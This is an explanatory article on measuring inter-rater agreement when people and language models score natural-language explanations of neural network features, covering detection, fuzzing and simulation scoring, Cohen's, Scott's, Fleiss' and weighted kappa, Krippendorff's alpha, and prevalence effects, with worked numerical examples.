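# Inter-rater agreement in scoring natural-language explanations of neural features

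## What is being rated, and by whom?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which raters reach the same result when they independently label or grade the same items. The usual example is two doctors reading the same set of X-rays. In interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks work internally, raters judge short explanations in ordinary language, each describing what one internal part of a network responds to. The raters may be people or language models.

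A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each token. One position in such a list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) points out that a single neuron often activates on unrelated kinds of text. A single short description therefore rarely fits a neuron.

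Researchers train sparse autoencoders to get round this problem. These small networks rewrite the model's activations as a weighted sum of a much larger number of directions, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Researchers explain these directions in the same way as neurons, and "feature" can mean either. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token. They therefore treat inactivity as a feature's default and activation as the thing to explain.

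One feature from a dictionary for Google's model Gemma 2 9B can serve as an example throughout. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) obtained two different explanations for it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each, they showed a second language model, the explainer, forty short texts on which the feature activates, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a concise description of the pattern. When the texts came only from the feature's strongest activations, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that "separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". When the texts came from the whole range of activations, it gave a broader description that included zones and cushions as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television series about Buffy.

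### The two rating tasks

In a fit judgment, the rater reads an explanation and a text and says whether the text matches. Suppose raters are given the narrow buffer explanation and three invented snippets: "the lab ran out of phosphate buffer", "my uncle is a film buff" and "rain is likely on Tuesday". Most would accept the phosphate buffer snippet and reject the other two. With the wide explanation, they would accept the film buff snippet too. Raters don't see the activations, so they don't need to know anything about the network.

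A model rater receives the same material as a prompt. Paulo and colleagues supply an explanation and five texts in shuffled order, and the model returns a list of ones and zeros. Their prompt includes a solved example whose explanation is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The solution accepts a sentence about a tight end, rejects one about a defensive end, and accepts one about tackles and guards. A careful human could object that if tackles and guards count, a defensive end should too, and that if only tight ends count, the sentence about tackles and guards should be rejected. The explanation doesn't make clear which positions count, so two attentive raters can disagree about which texts match it.

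Some designs narrow the question by marking tokens. The prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists an explanation and several snippets with the activating tokens marked, and the model rater must return one yes-or-no value per snippet. Other designs ask for a grade and then convert it to a yes or no. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studies explanations of "experts", which are sub-networks that a model switches on for only some tokens. Its model rater grades each match from 0 to 4, and grades of 2 or higher count as a yes. Grade 2 means a plausible but ambiguous or incomplete match, so these doubtful cases all count as a yes. Human raters then did the same yes-or-no task on 150 texts, with two people rating each text.

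A quality rating is a grade for the explanation as a whole. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings in *From Input to Output* for explanations that connect what activates a feature with what the feature does to the model's output. In their example, a feature activates on "cat" and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The model rater receives the proposed explanation, the texts that activate the feature, and the changes in output when the researchers strengthen it, then gives a grade from 1 to 5. Two interpretability researchers graded the same 40 features on a five-point scale without seeing the model's grades or each other's.

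The model's rubric shows how much a scale can leave to interpretation. A 5 requires a specific, strongly supported relation with no salient contradictions, and a 3 means a plausible relation with weak grounding. A 2 means the evidence contradicts the proposed relation and a 1 means no relation has support, though many people would swap these two scores.

A quality rating can also be an average of scores for individual texts. In Paulo and colleagues' study, human raters graded an explanation against one text at a time, from 1 for an unrelated explanation to 4 for one that describes the activation, and the feature's grade was the mean over at least five texts. Templeton and colleagues had the model Claude 3 Opus rate roughly a thousand activations of each feature they examined closely. Because they used only activating texts, their ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature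 fires. The sample excludes texts that match the description but don't activate the feature, which favors explanations that are too broad.

### Why people rate only a sample

At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to rate a dictionary of 34 million features. Human studies are far smaller. Paulo and colleagues collected human grades for 81 explanations, and *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training sparse autoencoders, had people repeat the model rater's task on 30 features. Feldhus and Kopf find human evaluation less common in this field than in neighbouring areas of language research. Besides the cost, they blame the ambiguity of the task and a tradition of writing explanations for experts.

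Automation began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older GPT-2 XL and score the explanations. Contractors also wrote and evaluated explanations for comparison. By Feldhus and Kopf's count, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received an explanation that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and no human team would have searched through the rest to find them.

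Researchers now produce scores in large numbers. *DECODE* (2026) covers a dictionary of 16,384 features, with three explanations per feature and three scores per explanation, for a total of 147,456 scores. Chen (2026) observes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that researchers use such scores to decide which dictionary or explainer is better. An unreliable score can therefore mislead people who never read the explanations.

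### How the automated scores work

Detection scoring tests an explanation's fit by checking whether a model rater can use the explanation alone to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Researchers know the correct answers because they have recorded the feature's activations. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. Chen defines the score as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating texts the rater accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects. In a hypothetical case, a rater that accepts 56 of the 100 activating texts and rejects 92 of the 100 non-activating ones scores (0.56 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.74. Guessing scores 0.5. The narrow buffer explanation's actual score was also 0.74, and the wide one's was 0.93.

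The choice of non-activating texts matters a lot. Most features fire on less than 0.1 percent of the data, so a random text will seldom contain the word "buffer". Such a text is easy to reject, and rejecting it doesn't show whether the explanation describes the right context or only the right word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder texts, on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires.

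Fuzzing scoring works at the level of tokens. The model rater is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the explanation describes the marked tokens. In some texts the marks are on the tokens where the feature activated, and in others they are on the wrong tokens. The buffer explanations scored 0.80 (narrow) and 0.95 (wide). Fuzzing and detection can give very different scores for the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose explanation was, roughly, verbs that link a subject to further information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the rater could identify a marked "is needed" as that kind of verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing, because such verbs appear in a great many sentences and the rater could not tell which ones mattered without the marks.

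Simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, asks for more than a yes or no. The model rater reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured activations, taken over all tokens of all the texts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar{a})(\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

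Here $a$ is the measured activation of a token, $\hat{a}$ is the predicted one, and a bar denotes an average. For example, if the measured activations for the five words "the buffer zone was mined" are 0, 8, 4, 0, 0 and the rater predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, the numerator is 56 and the denominator is 64, so r = 0.875. The rater found the peak on "buffer" but missed the weaker activation on "zone".

Features activate so rarely that a random sample of text would contain few activations to predict. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of the most strongly activating texts and random ones. Simulation is also the strictest of the three scores about location. In Paulo and colleagues' study, an explanation that described web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but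 only 0.19 on simulation, because the rater had to work out which pieces of each address would activate the feature.

Simulation is also the most expensive of the three. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Meta's Llama 70B as the rater, scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. They put the cost of writing explanations for a million features at $200, so even detection costs nearly thirty times as much per feature as writing the explanation.

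### Three comparisons

Studies compare human raters with each other, human raters with model raters, and raters with the measured activations. All three comparisons can be called agreement or accuracy, but they measure different things.

Return to the film buff. Two people and a model all read the narrow buffer explanation, and all of them reject the snippet. Human agrees with human and human agrees with model. If the feature does activate on "buff", as the wide explanation suggests, then a detection test marks all three of them wrong. They have read the explanation correctly, and the explanation is at fault. A low detection score is thus compatible with perfect agreement among raters, and for a poor explanation that is the result one would hope for. (Raters can also share a mistake of their own, which is a separate problem.)

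Lasy and colleagues made all three comparisons in one study. On their 150 texts, two humans gave the same label 81 percent of the time, and a human and the model rater agreed 86 percent of the time. To compare the model rater with the network's real behaviour, they used a larger set of texts and a different measure, F1, which combines the share of the rater's yes answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. At the same layer of the network, F1 was about 0.46, compared with 0.26 for a rater that always answered yes. Percentage agreement and F1 are on different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The human comparison supports using the model to read explanations, while the modest F1 shows that those explanations only partly predicted the network's behaviour.

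Measured activations can also replace the rater's judgment of fit altogether. For one part of their explanations, Liu and colleagues have a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. They then run the prompts through the network and measure the activations.

### Single texts and whole features

Agreement also depends on the unit that researchers count. For example, two raters might judge ten texts for one feature, with one accepting only the first five and the other only the last five. They would disagree on every text, but if the feature's grade is the share of accepted texts, they would give it the same grade.

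Raters can also agree on nearly every answer while the scores derived from those answers correlate less closely. In the user study of *C²R*, three people each made 450 predictions about whether a feature would activate on a text. Their answers matched those of the model rater, GPT-5-mini, 97.3 percent of the time, but the correlation between the scores derived from human and model answers was only 0.74. If the predictions were spread evenly, each person made 15 per feature, and a mismatch rate of 2.7 percent comes to fewer than one differing answer for every two features. When most features have nearly the same score, a single differing answer can change their order.

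## How do kappa statistics correct for chance agreement?

Part of any match rate, including the 97.3 percent in *C²R*, would arise even if the raters never read the texts. Two people who label texts "yes" or "no" by tossing coins will agree about half the time. If they choose at random among three equally likely labels, they will agree only a third of the time, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard guide to these statistics for language data. Percentage agreement therefore favors schemes with few labels. It also rises when one label is much more common than the rest, which can make a corrected figure look surprisingly low. A figure must allow for both effects to be comparable across studies.

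### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters read an explanation for each of 100 texts and judge whether the text fits.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| **First rater: no** | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| **Total** | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 texts, 40 yes and 40 no, so the observed agreement is 0.80. *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960) estimates chance agreement from each rater's own totals. The first rater says yes to 52 percent of the texts and the second to 48 percent. If the two labelled independently at those rates, both would say yes to 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496 of the texts, and both would say no to 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.499.

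So about 50 of the 80 matches would have turned up anyway. The raters achieved 30 matches beyond chance, out of a possible 50. Kappa is that fraction:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.499}{1 - 0.499} = 0.60$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often, which might happen if one rater misread the instructions and swapped the labels.

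The formula calculates the chance figure from each rater's yes rate, using one possible model of random labelling. The figure doesn't mean that the raters guessed on half the texts, and we can't tell from the table whether they did. Even careful raters who never guess have yes rates, so the formula still gives a chance figure for them.

A kappa from 100 texts is also uncertain. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, corrected the earlier formulas for its standard error, which tended to overestimate it. Applied to the table above, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.76. For many studies of feature explanations, an interval calculated this way is too narrow because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 texts come in groups of ten per explanation,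 one ambiguous explanation can produce several disagreements at once.

### Scott's pi and the lenient rater

Scott proposed a similar coefficient, pi, in *Reliability of Content Analysis* (1955), five years before Cohen's kappa. Pi uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. It pools both raters' labels and assumes that each rater would draw from this pool. In the example, the raters gave 52 + 48 = 100 yes labels out of 200, so the pooled yes rate is 0.50 and chance agreement is 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50. Pi is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, the same as kappa to two decimals.

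The two coefficients differ when one rater is more lenient than the other. A lenient rater might accept the film buff text, and other loosely related texts, as fitting the narrow buffer explanation. If there are still 80 matches and 20 mismatches, but the first rater says yes in every mismatch, the first rater says yes to 60 texts and the second to 40. The pooled rate is still 0.50 and pi is still 0.60. Cohen's chance agreement falls to 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48, so kappa rises slightly to 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.615, even though the raters' standards now differ more.

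Artstein and Poesio argue that pi and kappa measure different things, so this is not the paradox some statisticians have called it. They give the example of a person who consults two stock analysts, an optimist who usually recommends buying and a pessimist who usually recommends selling. The two will often disagree, so their advice is hard to reproduce with another pair of analysts. But when both say "buy", the advice is more credible than the same advice from two optimists. Pi measures how reproducible the labels are regardless of who does the labelling, while kappa gives some indication of how far to trust the labels on which these two raters agree.

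By that reasoning, pi fits most studies of explanations better. Researchers usually have a small sample rated twice so that they can rely on a single rater, often a model, for everything else. If the model is systematically more lenient than people, that leniency affects every score it produces, and there is no good reason to attribute part of the resulting disagreement to chance. In practice, the choice seldom changes a conclusion. Kappa is never lower than pi on the same data, and the gap is usually tiny. Artstein and Poesio report that it took a lot of experimentation to construct an example in which the two fell on opposite sides of 0.80, a common cutoff, with kappa at 0.8013 and pi at 0.7995.

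A still older coefficient, S, bases chance agreement only on the number of labels. With two labels, chance agreement is always one half, and S for the example is again 0.60. A weakness of S is that it changes if the researchers add a third option, "unsure", that nobody picks. Chance agreement drops to one third and S rises to 0.70, although no rater has changed an answer. Kappa and pi don't change, because an unused label has a rate of zero and adds nothing to chance agreement.

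### Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters

Three raters can partly agree on a text, with two saying yes and one saying no. In *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, Fleiss (1971) generalized kappa to this case. Different texts can have different raters, as long as every text gets the same number of labels.

The method counts how many pairs of raters agree. Three raters form three pairs, so if two say yes and one says no, only one pair agrees. Here are invented results for five snippets and the narrow buffer explanation (something that separates or protects).

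| Snippet | Yes | No | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the lab ran out of phosphate buffer" | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| "a buffer zone between the two armies" | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| "they planted a hedge along the motorway" | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| "my uncle is a film buff" | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| "rain is likely on Tuesday" | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Observed agreement is the average over the snippets, (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 5 = 0.733. For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled all the labels. Nine of the 15 are yes, a rate of 0.60, so two labels drawn at those rates match with probability 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is (0.733 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.44. In general, for $N$ items, $c$ raters per item and $n_{ik}$ raters who put item $i$ in category $k$,

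$$A_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{c(c-1)}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all labels that fall in category $k$.

When three raters choose between two labels, at least two of them must give the same label, so at least one of the three rater pairs agrees on every text. Raw pairwise agreement therefore never falls below one third, and it looks respectable even for texts that divide the raters as much as possible.

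Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, but it extends Scott's pi because it pools the raters' labels. A true extension of Cohen's kappa keeps a separate yes rate for each rater, and Artstein and Poesio note that papers claiming to report that version often report Fleiss' coefficient instead. The mix-up does little harm with a large panel. When Artstein and Poesio compared pooled and individual rates in an annotation study with 18 people, the results never differed beyond the third decimal.

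The pooling matters more when one of the raters is a model. The counts in the table above don't record who gave which label, so a Fleiss' kappa for two people and a model can't show whether the model is usually the one that disagrees. Researchers who want to know this should also report agreement for each pair of raters.

### Weighted kappa for quality ratings

All the coefficients so far treat any disagreement as total. That is reasonable for yes-or-no ratings, but two raters who give an explanation 4 and 3 out of 4 nearly agree. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement.

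It is easiest to derive from a rewritten kappa. If $D_o = 1 - A_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e = 1 - A_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = 1 - \frac{1 - A_o}{1 - A_e} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the 100 fit judgments this is 1 − 0.20 / 0.501 = 0.60, as before. Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch as 1 in both $D_o$ and $D_e$. Weighted kappa replaces that 1 with a penalty $d_{ij}$ for the combination of grades $i$ and $j$:

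$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of explanations to which the first rater gave grade $i$ and the second gave grade $j$. The share expected by chance, $e_{ij}$, is the first rater's rate for $i$ times the second rater's rate for $j$. With $k$ grades, the linear penalty is the distance between the two grades as a fraction of the largest possible distance, $|i-j|/(k-1)$. The quadratic penalty is the square of that fraction, so it penalizes small disagreements much less.

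Suppose two pairs of raters, A and B, each grade 100 explanations from 1 to 4. For simplicity, every rater gives each grade 25 times, so all 16 combinations of grades are equally likely by chance. Four of them are exact matches, six are one grade apart, four are two apart and two are three apart. The raters in pair A often differ by a single grade. The raters in pair B nearly always agree, except on 20 explanations where one gives the top grade and the other gives the bottom grade.

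| Grades apart | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty | Expected by chance | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 37.5 | 34 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 | 2 | 20 |

With linear weights, pair A's penalties add up to 34/3 + 8/3 + 2 = 16, against 41.7 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 16/41.7 = 0.62. The same steps give the other values.

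| Weights | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| None (every mismatch counts as 1) | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Linear | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic | 0.73 | 0.28 |

Pair B looks far more reliable without weights, but far less reliable with quadratic weights. Both results are valid. The raters in pair B hold opposite views on 20 explanations, and whether that is worse than frequent small differences depends on what the grades are for.

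Real data usually resemble pair A, with many near misses and few extreme disagreements, so quadratic weights tend to make agreement look higher. Van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, cites an earlier comparison of 20 published tables in which quadratic weights gave the higher value in 19. He warns that researchers can pick lenient weights to get a high score, and recommends choosing the weights before collecting any data. He suggests quadratic weights if only large disagreements are a problem, and linear weights if there is no particular reason to use another scheme.

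The penalties don't have to follow the numbering of the grades. In a worked example by Fleiss and colleagues, with 200 hypothetical cases in three categories, a mismatch between categories 1 and 3 gets partial credit, while one between 1 and 2 gets none. Ordinary kappa is 0.429 in this example, and weighted kappa is 0.508. Custom penalties could help with rubrics like the one in *From Input to Output*, whose two lowest grades are easy to swap. Confusing a 1 with a 2 in that rubric seems less serious than confusing a 2 with a 3, but linear and quadratic schemes penalize both equally.

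When a study converts grades to yes or no, the relevant figure is ordinary, unweighted kappa on the converted labels. *RouterInterp*, for example, sets its cutoff at 2, so raters who give a 1 and a 2 disagree on the label, while raters who give a 2 and a 4 agree.

### Krippendorff's alpha and missing labels

In rating studies, every rater rarely scores every item, because people stop halfway, skip texts or receive different batches. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used 20 datasets to test whether models can replace annotators. Eleven of these datasets did not meet the requirement of earlier tests that the same people label every item. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha because this statistic allows for several raters, missing labels and ordered scales.

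Alpha has the same form as the rewritten kappa:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha differs in how it counts labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates observed and expected disagreement using only labels that can be paired with another label on the same item. An item with four labels contributes all six of its pairs, an item with two contributes its one pair, and an item with one label is excluded. Each remaining item counts in proportion to its number of labels.

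A small invented case has three raters and six texts, with a dash for a missing label.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Text 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | yes | yes | no | yes | – | – |
| **Rater 2** | yes | yes | no | no | no | – |
| **Rater 3** | yes | – | no | no | no | yes |

Text 6 has only one label, so it is excluded, leaving 13 labels, six yes and seven no. The raters disagree only on text 4, where two of the three pairs are mismatches. Text 4 has three of the 13 labels, so the observed disagreement is 3/13 × 2/3 = 0.154.

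The expected disagreement is the probability that two of the 13 labels, drawn at random without replacement, differ. This is 2 × (6 × 7) / (13 × 12) = 0.538, so alpha is 1 − 0.154 / 0.538 = 0.71. If the researchers had kept only the three texts with complete labels, they would have discarded two texts on which the raters agreed, and alpha would have been 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but it doesn't account for why they are missing. If raters skip the texts they find confusing, the remaining labels will overstate agreement, and no coefficient can correct for this.

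The other difference between alpha and pi is that alpha draws labels without replacement, which corrects for small samples. In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers label ten items and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, while Scott's pi for the same labels is 0.048. With the 100 fit judgments from the start of this section, alpha is 0.602 and pi is 0.600, so the correction makes almost no difference.

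For ordered grades, alpha uses a distance between labels, much like the penalties in weighted kappa. The interval version uses squared differences between the grades. The ordinal version uses ranks, so the distance between two grades depends on how many ratings lie between them, and unused grades add nothing. Krippendorff computes several versions for one set of labels, in which four observers labeled 12 items and seven of the 48 labels are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 with ordinal distances and 0.849 with interval distances. Readers therefore need to know which distance a paper used when it reports alpha for quality ratings.

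Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the one measure for all coding data. This is a reasonable proposal because alpha covers nearly every design that feature studies use. Artstein and Poesio also favor such coefficients for many language tasks, but they add that the values are harder to interpret because researchers can choose how to define distance.

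### Choosing a coefficient

The study's design mostly determines which kappa statistic to use. The rest depends on whether the researchers care about two particular raters or about anyone who might follow the same instructions.

| Rating task | Raters | Scale | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit judgments, to compare two particular raters | Two, both labelling every text | Yes or no | Cohen's kappa |
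| Fit judgments, to check that other raters would give the same labels | Two, both labelling every text | Yes or no | Scott's pi |
| Fit judgments by a panel | Three or more, with the same number of labels on every text | Yes or no | Fleiss' kappa |
| Quality ratings | Two, both grading every explanation | Ordered grades, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, with weights fixed in advance |
| Fit judgments with missing labels | Two or more, in any combination | Yes or no | Krippendorff's alpha, nominal distance |
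| Quality ratings by a panel, or with missing grades | Two or more, in any combination | Ordered grades | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal or interval distance |

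## Why can raters agree 90 percent of the time and have a low kappa?

Kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance, and chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. In the invented results below, two raters judge whether texts fit an explanation, and they agree on 90 of the 100 texts in each of two samples.

| | Balanced sample | Sparse sample |
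|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 45 | 4 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters say no | 45 | 86 |
| **Observed agreement** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Chance agreement** | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| **Kappa** | 0.80 | 0.39 |

In the sparse sample, each rater says yes to only nine texts. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said no to 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828 of the texts and yes to 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008, so chance agreement is 0.836. The raters' actual agreement is 6.4 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 16.4. In the balanced sample, it is 40 points above chance, out of a possible 50.

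A match rate of 90 percent is also less impressive here than it sounds, because the raters would have agreed on 82 of the 100 texts even if they had never accepted the same one. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) similarly points out that two raters who each say yes 90 percent of the time must agree on at least 80 percent of the items. The low kappa also reflects a real weakness, since both raters accepted only four of the 14 sparse texts that at least one of them accepted.

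### How the choice of texts changes kappa

Most features don't activate on almost any text, so a random sample of texts would look like the sparse sample or contain even fewer activating texts. Detection scoring avoids this by using equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. Researchers choose this mix, and it can change kappa a great deal even if the raters behave exactly the same way.

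Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, analyze this with a simple model. Each rater has a fixed probability of accepting a text that fits and a fixed probability of rejecting one that doesn't, and the raters make their mistakes independently. If both probabilities are 0.95, the results depend on prevalence, the share of texts that truly fit:

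| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.905 | 0.02 |

The raters are equally careful in every row. At a prevalence of 1 percent, 1,000 texts include ten that fit. Each rater accepts nine or ten of those, plus about 50 of the other 990 by mistake. Because the two raters make different mistakes, each rejects about four-fifths of the texts the other accepts. A text that confuses one rater may well confuse another, so real raters probably share some mistakes, and kappa would then fall less steeply. Adding harder non-activating texts would change the raters' error rates as well as the share of texts that fit.

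Erdmann and colleagues apply the model to a study in which four physicians examined the chests of 24 patients. Kappa for one of the signs was 0.50, which would fit a prevalence of 10 percent. If only 1 percent of patients had the sign, physicians with the same skill would get a kappa of 0.10. Erdmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should randomly sample the population they want the result to apply to, and they criticize papers that recommend balanced samples. The teaching page *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing positive and negative cases when planning a study.

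A practical reason to balance the sample is that kappa estimates are less precise when one label is rare. In simulations by Erdmann and colleagues with two raters, 100 items and the same 95 percent accuracy, the standard error of kappa was 0.04 at a prevalence of 50 percent and 0.13 at 1 percent, where it was nearly as large as kappa itself. A single label can also change kappa substantially when few items are accepted. If two raters accept the same two texts out of 100 and reject the rest, kappa is 1. If one of them changes one yes to a no, it drops to 0.66.

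Both designs are defensible. A balanced sample shows how well raters can tell fitting texts from non-fitting ones under detection-test conditions, while a random sample shows how reproducible their labels would be if they searched ordinary text for matches to an explanation. A kappa of 0.80 on a balanced sample is therefore not evidence that kappa would be 0.80 on a random one.

### Raters who say yes at different rates

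Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, examine two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. One is the prevalence effect. The other is that, for the same percentage agreement, kappa can be much higher when raters differ in leniency. In two of their tables, the raters agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 70 items and the other to 60, but 0.26 when they say yes to 60 and 30.

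Two indices make both effects visible in the formula. Suppose that out of $N$ texts, both raters say yes to $a$ and no to $d$, only the first says yes to $b$, and only the second says yes to $c$. The prevalence index is $P = (a-d)/N$ and the bias index is $B = (b-c)/N$. Substituting them into the kappa formula gives

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{2(1-A_o)}{1 - P^2 + B^2}$$

If the observed agreement $A_o$ stays fixed, kappa falls as the labels become more unbalanced and rises as the raters' yes rates differ more. In the sparse sample, $P$ is −0.82 and $B$ is 0, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.328 = 0.39.

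In practice, agreement usually falls when raters have different standards. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people and three language models judged 24 explanations of why a computer program had failed a test. On brevity, the models passed 90 percent of the explanations on average, while the people passed 58 percent. With these pass rates, people and models could agree on at most 68 percent of the labels, and they agreed on 58 percent. The published rates give kappas of 0.07, 0.02 and −0.01 for the three models, so any increase from the bias effect was trivial compared with the lost agreement. The models' leniency was only part of the problem, since the 12 people did not all agree on the brevity of any explanation.

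The results for actionability, meaning whether an explanation offers concrete next steps, show that a high match rate can be misleading. People passed 90.3 percent of the explanations on this criterion. One model, Grok-4.1-fast, passed all of them and therefore agreed with people 90.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of exactly 0. The other two models had kappas of 0.13 and 0.00. Porbeck and colleagues consider the models a reliable proxy for people on this criterion because average agreement was 87.5 percent, but passing every explanation would have produced higher agreement. Because people passed nearly all the explanations, the study couldn't show whether the models would detect a bad one.

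### Competing remedies

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to kappa for lopsided data. The table below gives their values for the two samples at the start of this section. The last column is for two raters who each say yes to a random 9 percent of the texts without reading them.

| | Balanced sample | Sparse sample | Random labels, 9% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
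| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Prevalence-adjusted kappa (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK) sets both indices in the formula to zero, which leaves $2A_o - 1$. For two labels, this is the older coefficient S, which sets chance agreement at one half, so it contains no information beyond percentage agreement. Erdmann and colleagues still recommend the same formula, under another name, as one option for very lopsided data, because its zero point is clear and it doesn't change with prevalence. However, it can't distinguish the sparse sample from the balanced one.

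Gwet introduced AC1, which uses a different idea of chance from kappa's, in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) and explains the reasoning in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. Kappa's chance term treats every label as if it could have been random. Gwet thinks this is implausible because raters label textbook cases with little or no error and guess only on hard ones. AC1 is meant to be the share of items on which raters agree after chance agreements are removed from the sample.

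Nobody knows which items the raters guessed, so Gwet estimates the share of guesses from the raters' average yes rate, $\pi$, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$. This share is 1 when half the labels are yes and 0 when all the labels are the same. Two raters guessing between two options agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the estimated share, or $2\pi(1-\pi)$. For the sparse sample, the estimated share of guesses is 4 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.328 and chance agreement is 0.164. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.88.

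AC1 therefore depends on the assumption that lopsided labels indicate little guessing. This may be true if the raters are sure that most texts don't fit, but a rater who rejects everything unread also produces lopsided labels. Vach and Gerke point out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same yes rate *disagree*. So at a fixed level of agreement, AC1 goes up as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa goes down. In their example of two raters who each say yes to 90 percent of items and agree as little as possible, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. For the model that passed every explanation on actionability, AC1 would be 0.89.

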